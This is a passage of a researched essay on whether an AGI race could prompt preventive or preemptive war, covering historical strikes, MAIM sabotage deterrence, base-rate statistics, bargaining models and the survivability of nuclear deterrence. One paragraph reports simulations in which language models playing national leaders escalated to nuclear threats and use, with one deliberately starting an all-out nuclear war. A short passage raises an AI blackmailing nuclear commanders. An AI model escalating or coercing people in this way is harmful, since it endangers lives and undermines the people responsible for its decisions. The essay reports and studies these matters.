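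It is less clear that the 1981 attack worked. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapon without a firm plan, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a much larger secret programme. Levy warns that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years.

Iran was a harder target. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed several senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine hit a nuclear complex at Isfahan with cruise missiles. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June. The bombing badly damaged the plants, but inspectors could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms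 of highly enriched uranium. Early in 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a much larger war. In March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Those attacks make it easier to imagine that a country at war would treat data centres as targets, though Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

The decisions not to attack are just as informative. While the United States was the only nuclear power, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. But the United States had only a few dozen bombs as late as 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American officials also thought they had more time. In September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the first Soviet test would most likely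 come in mid-1953, though it had taken place a few weeks earlier.

President Kennedy was especially worried about a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev about working together to stop it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage. A State Department analysis concluded in 1964 that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which might only delay the programme. That September, President Lyndon Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

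In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for weapons. North Korea had many artillery pieces within range of Seoul. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, military leaders told President Bill Clinton that a war might cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and helped arrange a deal to freeze North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

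In all three cases where the United States held back from attacking a country that did not yet have a usable nuclear arsenal, either the target or its allies could do a lot of damage without nuclear weapons, or the American government doubted that an attack would achieve enough. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria when neither was in a good position to retaliate. Iran could retaliate when Israel attacked it in 2025, but Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, the year before. Expected retaliation seems to have mattered a great deal in these decisions, even though Fuhrmann and Kreps found that frightened governments will accept substantial harm.

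### Burdette and Demelash's framework

Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in their RAND study, later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They expect a state to attack preventively when it thinks that a large shift in power will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival and that force is a worthwhile way to stop the shift. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables they use to assess the danger.

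The first is the shift in power that leaders expect. A state that falls behind has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, but it has more reason to act at once if AI systems rapidly improve themselves and change the military balance within months.

Whether a preventive attack would work also matters. A few large data centres could be tempting targets, but the attacker would have to know which sites were important and whether the work could continue elsewhere. Israel had an easier task in 1981 because it had only one reactor to find.

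The decision to attack also depends on what the attacker could lose, which could range from almost nothing in a covert cyberattack to the losses of a nuclear war. Mueller points out that some ways of attacking AI projects carry so little risk that a state might try them even with a tiny chance of success. Better defences discourage an attack only if the attacker would lose something by failing.

The remaining variable is how inevitable a conflict seems. Burdette and Demelash count both war and excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict. A state that expects fairly peaceful relations with its rival can tolerate a large shift in power, as Britain did with the United States. Relations between the United States and China are much worse than that, but each has lived with the other's nuclear weapons since 1964.

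Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit for whoever develops it first. Leaders who also thought they could attack without starting a general war might take the gamble. These conditions all concern beliefs, so a government could go to war over an advantage that AGI would never have given its rival. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from this that advisers who persuade leaders that powerful AI is coming may also make them more willing to attack.

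Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to keep an AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one. This reverses the usual picture, in which the losing state is the desperate one, but it makes some sense. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may be able to use it in the attack. A lagging state would have to risk a war over a system it had never seen, against a rival that might be about to become much stronger.

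The early nuclear age is a partial counterexample, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack to keep it. It had less reason to attack than an AGI monopolist might, because a few dozen bombs would not have won a quick victory. However, an early AGI that had not yet changed anyone's armed forces would not win a quick victory either.

### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

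If states are likely to attack a dangerous AI project, the prospect of attack might discourage anyone from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy around this idea, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the superpowers are already in this position.

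They describe a ladder of responses. A rival would begin with espionage and could then covertly sabotage the training of a new system, for example to make it perform badly. If this failed, the rival could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and physical strikes would be a last resort. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would make the ladder clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of AI projects.

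The proposal has one advantage over nuclear deterrence. A threat to destroy cities is hard to believe because carrying it out invites the same in return, but a threat to ruin a training run is easier to believe because it is much less extreme. If deterrence failed at the lowest levels of escalation, the result might be some broken equipment and a diplomatic crisis.

Critics of the proposal doubt that the threat could work. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response published by RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack.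 Mazarr summarises these objections and adds his own in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

They add that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might be able to block their attack. It would therefore have a reason to hurry and hide its progress, and its rivals would have a reason to attack early and on weak evidence. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

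Some of these objections apply mainly to the most severe attacks. A saboteur that can spoil a single training run does not need to hit hundreds of targets, and a clear threshold matters less for a cyberattack than for a bombing raid. Nuclear powers have also managed for decades without agreeing exactly what would make them use their weapons. But a mild threat may not deter a state that expects enormous benefits from AGI, and its rival would then have to escalate or give up.

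*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology, but insecure enough for rival governments to follow their progress and sabotage them. Companies have strong reasons to improve their security, and AI may help them do it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

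Mazarr also disputes the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could get away with a first strike. MAIM would make first strikes a normal part of the system, with each side always threatening to attack before the other had done anything violent. He thinks sudden dominance is unlikely, because AI will improve in many small steps and much faster in some fields than in others. He expects most of the danger to come from a series of smaller threats, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, which attacking a rival's data centres would not prevent.

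As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, share some information, invest in intelligence, and make their own AI infrastructure and wider society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops AGI first. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading out and hardening data centres so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

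This directly conflicts with MAIM, which works only if projects remain vulnerable. The commitment problem partly supports each side. Hardening makes an attack less likely to succeed, which is a reason not to try. But it doesn't reduce the shift in power that a rival fears, and a rival that sees the hardening begin might attack before it is complete. Resilience probably works best if both countries build it gradually and each has some protection against whatever weapons the other's AI might produce.

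### Targets that have nuclear weapons

The obvious objection to the nuclear comparison is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. Most of the cases that make preventive attack look common would then be poor guides to an AI race. The example of the disputed province supports this objection, because prevention is irrational if the losses from war are large enough, even when power is shifting quickly.

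The 1969 case is the best historical test. China had exploded a hydrogen bomb two years earlier but had few ways to deliver one. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were seriously considering an attack or wanted to frighten China into negotiating. They did not attack, and talks began that autumn. China's small arsenal may have helped deter the Soviet Union, which was vastly stronger, although Soviet leaders also had good reason to fear a long war with China.

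The reply has less force against limited attacks. A nuclear power can threaten to destroy its enemy's cities if its own survival is at stake, but the same threat over a damaged data centre would be much harder to believe. Countries have attacked nuclear powers before without suffering nuclear retaliation. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona during the Gulf War of 1991, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's strategic bombers on their airfields. Both attacks took place during wars already under way, though, so they do not show that a government would start a war to stop an AI project.

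As Rendall and colleagues note, a nuclear power might take a greater risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Such a government would have to believe that AI was about to make its nuclear weapons useless. In his essay for the RAND collection, Fearon thinks this is very unlikely even with AGI. A state could keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and if missile defences became very good it could smuggle nuclear devices into its rival's territory. He concludes that fear of losing the race does not justify a preventive attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), agrees that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. IAPS also expects that China would have time to notice and respond unless progress is very sudden.

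If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, nuclear weapons discourage preventive war by exposing the attacker to retaliation. They also protect the state that loses the AGI race, so it has less to fear from peace. A preventive war between nuclear powers becomes attractive only to a government that believes its rival's deterrent, or its own, is about to stop working.

China may have other reasons to wait. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then put them to use faster than the Americans. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and think widespread use of AI is as important as having the best system. For a country with these views, espionage makes more sense than bombing, and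 an attack could destroy the research it hoped to copy.

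## What a handful of cases can and cannot show

Sceptics treat the three preemptive wars Reiter identified as evidence that fear of an attack rarely starts a war. People who worry about AI reply that those wars, and the crises that ended peacefully, took place under different conditions. Both arguments depend on how much we can infer from three cases about the chance of another preemptive war.

### The share of wars and the chance per crisis

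Three of the 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, or 3.8 percent, were preemptive. This percentage is not the chance that a dangerous crisis will end in a preemptive war, because it leaves out crises that end without a war, as most do.

The share of wars started out of fear can also change because other wars become more or less common. By Lindley's strictest coding, preemptive and preventive wars together rose from 15 percent of major wars in 1816–1900 to 30 percent in 1946–1997. Frightened states may have attacked more often, or ambitious states less often, and either would raise the percentage. Lindley warns that one kind of war can make up a large share of all wars and still be infrequent, if war is infrequent.

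Estimating the chance of preemptive war per crisis requires a list that includes crises that ended peacefully. International Crisis Behavior's *Version 16* (2025) lists 512 crises from 1918 to 2021. Under the project's definition, a state's leaders must perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, 2007). Two of Reiter's three preemptive wars fall within the period, and none of the attacks since 1995 that governments called preemptive clearly meets his test.

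| Compared with | Preemptive wars | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major wars, 1816–1997 | 3 of 79 | 3.8% | 0.8% to 10.7% |
| Militarised disputes since 1816 | 3 of about 2,300 | 0.13% | 0.03% to 0.4% |
| International crises, 1918–2021 | 2 of 512 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| States involved in those crises | 2 of 1,131 | 0.2% | 0.02% to 0.6% |

The 95 percent interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. If the true rate were at either end of the range, a count as extreme as the observed one would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. With only three cases in the roughly 180 years before Reiter's study, the range is so wide that the long-run average could have been anywhere from one preemptive war every 290 years to one every 20.

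Chance matters more here than disputes over which wars count as preemptive. The preemptive share of wars is 1.3 percent if only the Six-Day War counts and 7.6 percent if six wars do. Both figures lie inside the uncertainty interval for a count of three.

The real uncertainty is larger than the interval, because the calculation assumes that every crisis has the same odds and that none affects the next. In fact, governments learn from one another's disasters, and weapons change. The upper limit is still low enough to rule out, for the past century, a theory in which rivals in a crisis usually attack out of fear, however one codes the disputed cases. If even one crisis in 20 had led to preemption, there would have been about 26 preemptive wars since 1918.

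### Absent danger and managed danger

A low rate can mean there was little danger or people worked hard to contain it. Airliners rarely collide, but that does not show air traffic control is unnecessary.

Reiter's explanation, according to RAND, is that leaders know a crisis can create pressure to preempt, and use diplomacy to avoid wars they would rather not fight. They can also build forces that would survive an attack, stay out of crises or back down. Khrushchev backed down over Cuba, and the superpowers set up a hotline between their capitals the following year. When these measures work, a war that might have been preemptive never happens. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the cases we can observe differ systematically from those we would need to measure the danger.

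RAND also attributes the low count to secrecy. Leaders planning an attack usually hide it, so the victim has no chance to preempt. In December 1941, American commanders did not know that Japanese carriers were approaching Pearl Harbor. Some of the rarity of preemption therefore comes from successful surprise attacks rather than restraint. Better surveillance could make preemptive war more common by giving more victims enough warning to act.

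Selection also makes it hard to test whether first-strike advantage causes war. If both sides can see that something makes war more likely, they will adjust their demands and concessions to account for it. The crises that still become wars then differ from the others mainly in ways nobody could see beforehand. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) concludes that predictions of which crises will become wars will probably do little better than chance. A study could therefore find no link between first-strike advantage and war even if the danger was real.

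The same difficulty affects tests over longer periods. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, examines Jervis's argument that wars are more likely when technology, geography and politics favour the attacker. Even if wars had been no more common at such times, the argument could still be right, because states that feared strong attackers might have built fortresses or found allies, which would have hidden part of the effect.

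Three kinds of evidence could help to separate managed danger from absent danger:

- **Records of private discussions.** If leaders were managing a real danger, their papers should show them considering a first strike and accepting some cost to avoid one. The records from 1962 and 1973 fit this description. Able Archer does not, if Miles is right that Soviet commanders understood the exercise.
- **Periods when protection was missing.** Preemptive wars should cluster where forces were exposed and rivals had few ways to reassure each other. The war of June 1967 fits. The late 1950s do not fit as well, because American bombers were vulnerable on their bases and the Soviet Union did not attack them.
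- **Disputes that stopped early.** Researchers have also compiled a dataset of "near crises", which did not become full crises. If governments manage the danger by backing down early, rivals with vulnerable forces should have more of their disputes end this way than rivals with secure ones.

On present evidence, both explanations are probably right about different crises. The superpowers spent enormous sums on submarines and hardened silos because they feared a first strike, so their restraint seems to have come from managing that danger. In many other crises, states had little to gain by attacking first, so there was little danger to manage.

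The difference matters for AI because managed restraint carries over only if governments do similar work again. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers spent decades developing strategies and procedures for avoiding nuclear war, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could start by demonstrating restraint, which means taking steps to convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to trample them. They do not claim that this is the best option, but they think even a modest increase in rivals' confidence might be enough to avert a preventive war. If it worked, a later scholar counting wars would have no war to record, and might conclude that there had never been any danger.

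### Crises like the one people fear

The full list of 512 crises is a poor guide to a confrontation over AI because it includes both the Cuban missile crisis and disputes between states that could hardly hurt each other. Deciding which past cases to compare with a new one is called the reference class problem, and here that decision affects the answer far more than the statistical uncertainty does.

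RAND's framework for anticipatory attacks (its term for preemptive and preventive attacks together) suggests a better class. It uses two factors, how certain an enemy attack seems and how much a state would gain by acting first. A preemptive war is tempting only when both are high, and few crises meet that condition. In 109 of the crises between 1918 and 1994, for instance, only one side thought there was a crisis, so reciprocal fear could not arise. But excluding those crises raises the rate only from 0.4 to 0.5 percent.

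Narrowing the list further requires knowing what leaders believed about the timing of an attack, which the databases do not record. The well-known candidates are Germany in 1914, China in 1950, Cuba in 1962, Israel in 1967 and 1973, and Able Archer in 1983. By Reiter's count, three of these six led to a preemptive war.

| Crises included | Preemptive wars | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
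| All crises since 1918 | 2 of 512 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| The six candidates | 3 of 6 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| The six without 1914 and 1950 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.6% to 81% |
| The six plus 24 forgotten cases of restraint (hypothetical) | 3 of 30 | 10% | 2% to 27% |

A sceptic and a pessimist could agree about every event in these crises and still give estimates of 0.4 and 50 percent. The estimates depend heavily on a few judgements. Removing 1914 and 1950, on the grounds that the attackers were mainly worried about the longer term, halves the rate for the six. A strict reader might also remove 1973, when Israel had almost certain warning but little to gain from the strike its air force could carry out that day. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, questions whether even the Six-Day War belongs on the list.

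Wider definitions of preemption include events that are not wars. Schildkraut (2015), in *Where There Are Good Arms There Must Be Good Laws*, looked for preemptive force in disputes since the founding of the United Nations, most of which never became wars. He found that states have used it fairly consistently over time, despite the UN Charter. The Office of Net Assessment report describes the Manhattan Project as a "preemptive race" against Nazi Germany. By that standard, an AI race would be preemptive from the start, even if no one ever launched an attack.

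The 50 percent rate is almost certainly too high. Historians remember wars better than quiet decisions to wait, and Betts says there are "ample cases" in which preemption would have been justified but nobody attempted it. Those cases belong in the total. Lists of preemptive wars are also partly circular, because people take an attack as a sign that the attacker expected to be hit, while a government that waited can seem never to have been very afraid.

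RAND's case studies show how much the choice of cases can distort a rate. Eight of the 12 cases ended in an attack, but RAND chose them for their relevance to American policy and warns readers not to infer from them how often states strike first.

The true rate is therefore probably closer to 10 percent than to 50, although the 24 additional cases are invented. Even 10 percent would be about 25 times the rate for all crises. Preemptive wars may be rare mainly because the conditions for them are rare. If so, the low overall rate is weak evidence against the claim that AI would make those conditions common.

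### An illustrative forecast

Forecasters can use Bayesian reasoning to combine the historical record with doubts about whether it still applies. They start with an initial probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Let b be the risk of preemptive war per crisis under the old conditions, n the risk under new conditions, and c the probability that AI has created the new conditions. The forecast risk for the next crisis is then (1 − c) × b + c × n.

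The base rate for crises gives b = 0.4 percent. The values of c and n in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

| Chance that AI has changed the conditions (c) | New risk of 1% | New risk of 5% | New risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The forecast depends mostly on the historical record in the top left of the table and hardly at all on it in the bottom right. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI has changed the conditions, and that the new risk would be 1 percent, can more or less ignore AI. With a 50 percent chance and a new risk of 20 percent, the forecast is about 25 times the base rate, and nearly all of it comes from c and n. Sceptics and pessimists disagree mostly about those two numbers. More research on 1914 could improve the estimate of b, but c depends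 mostly on technical questions, such as whether AI could find submarines.

New crises would provide some evidence. Suppose that c starts at 20 percent and that 20 crises then pass without a preemptive war. If the new risk were 20 percent per crisis, that outcome would be very unlikely, so c should fall to about 0.3 percent. If the new risk were 5 percent, c should fall only to about 9 percent, and if it were 1 percent, only to 18 percent. A decade or two of peace could therefore rule out the most alarming theories but would count much less against moderate ones. The crises would also have to happen after AI had supposedly changed the conditions, so those of the early 2020s would provide little evidence.

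A small risk also adds up. Suppose that nuclear powers with advanced AI have one serious crisis every two years. At 0.4 percent per crisis, the yearly risk is only 0.2 percent, but over 50 years and 25 crises the chance of at least one preemptive war is about 10 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that AI has raised the risk to 5 percent per crisis, the 50-year figure is about 22 percent. (Multiplying out the average risk of 1.3 percent would give 28 percent, which is too high. AI has either changed the conditions for all 25 crises or for none of them.)

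The size of the loss also matters. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, a 0.4 percent chance of one means an average of 400,000 deaths per crisis. A government could accept the sceptics' estimate and still have good reason to spend a lot on hotlines, secure forces and inspections. The same calculation does not support striking first, because a first strike could start the war the government is trying to avoid.

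### An AI system as a party to the conflict

None of these rates applies directly to a conflict in which one party is an AI system. Human governments made all the decisions behind them, and some of what held those governments back, such as fear of death or the need for foreign aid, may have no equivalent for a machine. Uncertainty and the risk of retaliation could still matter to any system that weighs consequences, so Schelling's reasoning may still apply even though the base rate does not. Experiments with language models provide a little direct evidence. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, since overtaken by newer ones, play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95 percent of the games both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. In a scenario about fear of a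 first strike, Google's Gemini 3 Flash deliberately began an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. *The Prompt War* (2025) also gave a language model the role of a national leader considering a "preemptive war", but the enemy was only suspected of rebuilding its weapons, so Levy would call the war preventive. A model playing a president in a game has nothing to lose, and it may behave very differently from a system that expects people to shut it down. Tests that put current AI systems in that position would be better evidence about such a conflict than the decisions of governments in 1914 or 1967.

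## Whether striking first would pay

If AI makes preemptive war more likely, it will probably do so by changing what a state can expect to gain or lose by attacking first. The bargaining model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows how large that change would have to be.

### The bargaining model

Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave him alone than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. They are worse off than Schelling's householder and burglar, who have no wish to shoot a man who is leaving. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help the gunslingers, because if one kills the other, the dead man can't punish him at the next meeting.

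Suppose A and B disagree over how to divide a territory, or something else that each values at 1. In peace, A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does. Their losses from the war are c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the stake.

- By attacking, A can expect p_f − c_A. It keeps the peace only if x is at least that much.
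- If B attacks, B wins with probability 1 − p_s and can expect 1 − p_s − c_B. It keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − x, is at least that much, which means that x can be no more than p_s + c_B.
- Some value of x satisfies both sides only if p_f − c_A is no greater than p_s + c_B. Rearranging gives p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B.

A stable peace is possible as long as the advantage of striking first is no greater than the two sides' combined losses from the war.

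| Situation | p_f | p_s | Cost to each side | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest first-strike advantage | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Large first-strike advantage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | None |
| Large advantage, but nuclear weapons survive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

When the advantage of striking first is large and the losses from war are small, each side would need a share of at least 0.75 to keep the peace, but the two shares can total only 1. Both sides would still prefer an even split to both attacking at once, which would be worth only 0.35 to each, but neither could trust the other to stick to the split.

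Nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike make peace possible again because even a successful attacker would suffer heavy losses. A loss of 0.5, or half the value of the territory, is very low for a nuclear war. If each side expected to lose five times the territory's value, neither would attack, even if it got none of the territory in peace.

The model helps explain why preemptive wars have been rare even between enemies who distrusted each other. Striking first has usually improved a state's chances only somewhat, and war has usually been destructive. Fearon doubts that leaders thought peace was impossible even in 1914. They worried about striking first only late in the July crisis, and they also worried that looking like the aggressor would hurt them politically. The Six-Day War probably comes closer to the case in which no settlement exists.

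A smaller advantage can still contribute to war. If neither side gained anything by striking first, then with even odds and costs of 0.15, both sides would accept any settlement from 0.35 to 0.65. The modest advantage in the table cuts that range to a third of its width. Negotiators who aimed for an even split and missed by 0.1 would still avoid war with the wider range but not with the narrower one. Governments hide their strength and exaggerate their resolve, so they often misjudge what the other side will accept. Fearon thinks narrowing the range is the more realistic way for first-strike advantages to cause wars.

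AI could affect every part of the condition. It could make surprise more decisive or reduce the damage from retaliation. It could also raise the stake, so that the same losses would be smaller in comparison. Someone who believes that AI will bring permanent dominance may therefore think even a terrible war is worth the risk.

A lead in AI would not by itself have these effects. Suppose it gave A a 90 percent chance of winning if A attacked and an 80 percent chance even if B did. With costs of 0.15, settlements would exist from 0.75 to 0.95. B would get much less than before, but the range would be twice as wide as in the case of a modest advantage. In his paper on war since 1648, Fearon warns against confusing the two things. An invention that only one state has changes the balance of power. The offense-defense balance, which is how much better it is to attack than to defend, might not change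 at all. (B might also doubt that A would be content with its share for long, which is the commitment problem behind preventive war.)

A lead is more dangerous if it depends on surprise. If A could destroy B's forces by attacking first but would have only an even chance of winning if B attacked first, the gap between p_f and p_s might be 0.4 or more, and costs of 0.15 would not be enough to keep the peace.

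### Disarming a nuclear power

Between nuclear powers, the most important change would be the ability to carry out a disarming first strike, because it would increase the advantage of attacking and remove most of the harm the attacker would suffer. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that the danger is grave whoever wins if AGI undermines it.

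In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and no amount of intelligence can guarantee that. The defender can also make some choices at random. If a commander picks a patrol route by flipping a coin, even a superintelligence cannot know the route before the order goes out.

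Nobody could test the whole plan. An AI system could simulate the attack, but the simulation would depend on guesses about what the enemy was trying to hide. Fearon doubts that a government could even estimate its chance of success reliably.

Suppose a rival has five submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on the road. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and these chances are independent, it would have only about a 28 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each target.

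Tan gives a formula for when such a gamble is worthwhile, assuming that waiting is safe. If π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the cost of retaliation and I is the cost of the attack itself, victory must be worth at least (I + (1 − π) × D)/π. If the attack itself cost nothing, victory would have to be worth about two and a half times the cost of retaliation at a 28 percent chance of success, but only about 1 percent of it at a 99 percent chance. Better AI could therefore change the decision a great deal, but only if leaders had good reason to believe the higher figure.

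Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, gives another reason for doubt in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI may be a "fog of war machine" that helps the side that is hiding, for example by designing better decoys or working out how to mislead the enemy's sensors. Fearon reports that Geist also makes a stronger claim, that combining the data needed for a disarming strike may be too hard for any computer. The claim about deception is easier to accept, because it requires only that defenders can use AI too. Geist still thinks AI could greatly affect deterrence without making retaliatory forces vulnerable.

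Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of a country's nuclear weapons. He suspects a country facing such a system would have more urgent problems than nuclear deterrence.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. His date assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace, so faster progress would mean this happens sooner.

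A country could find submarines by combining faint clues from sonar, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a submarine can leave on the surface. Pimpale imagines a large constellation of radar satellites, satellites that use lasers to look up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find.

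In March 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, interviewed Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, about these ideas. Winter-Levy doubts that an attacker could find all of a defender's missile submarines. The search would cover tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A defender could also play recordings of submarines underwater as decoys. Because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, an attacker would have to find every submarine. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

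The Cold War gives some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that by the 1980s the United States could track almost all of the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Submarines can therefore become much easier to find for years at a time. Pimpale also describes a secret 1983 study that found that, on generous assumptions, a new type of American missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. But the United States did not attack, and Winter-Levy thinks it was never close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union completely.

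Mobile launchers are probably the easier target for AI to find. They are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles, and governments already have many pictures of them, some from public parades. American satellites and aircraft collect more data than human analysts can examine. AI could search this data much faster and narrow down the area an attacker would have to bombard.

The countermeasures are mostly simple. Lalwani mentions hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks and moving the real ones at night or under cloud, all of which a country behind in AI could do. In a crisis, it might also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, though that could provoke the attack it feared.

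But nets and decoys do not protect a truck parked in its garage. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be most practical in peacetime and without warning, when Russia and China keep their launchers at known bases and most submarines are in port. A rival could respond by keeping more of its forces on the move, though this would cost more and cause more accidents. A surprise attack in peacetime would not be preemptive, however, since the attacker would not be expecting to be hit. In a crisis that leads to preemption, both sides would probably have dispersed their forces already, so a disarming strike would be hardest when they most fear an attack.

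### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker might not need to destroy every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that autonomous weapons could attack command centres especially quickly, and AI-assisted hackers might disable warning systems or delay messages. Pimpale doubts that AI could take over launch systems outright, but he thinks it could confuse the people running them. He notes that missiles fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, before leaders had time to order a response.

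Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible of these dangers and the hardest to assess. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers as deep as 700 metres. An attacker who tested its software on the real network would risk discovery, and the test might be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war. Keeping these systems off outside networks, as Fearon recommends, helps but is no guarantee, since Stuxnet infected Iranian machines that were not connected to the internet.

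Even a successful attack on the command network might only delay retaliation. The Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to make retaliation possible after such an attack. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the country, so an attacker would still have to find the submarines.

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike by stopping the missiles that survived. Pimpale says the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. China has hundreds of missiles, but the United States could engage only 11 if it fired four interceptors at each, and it would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11, assuming the misses were independent.

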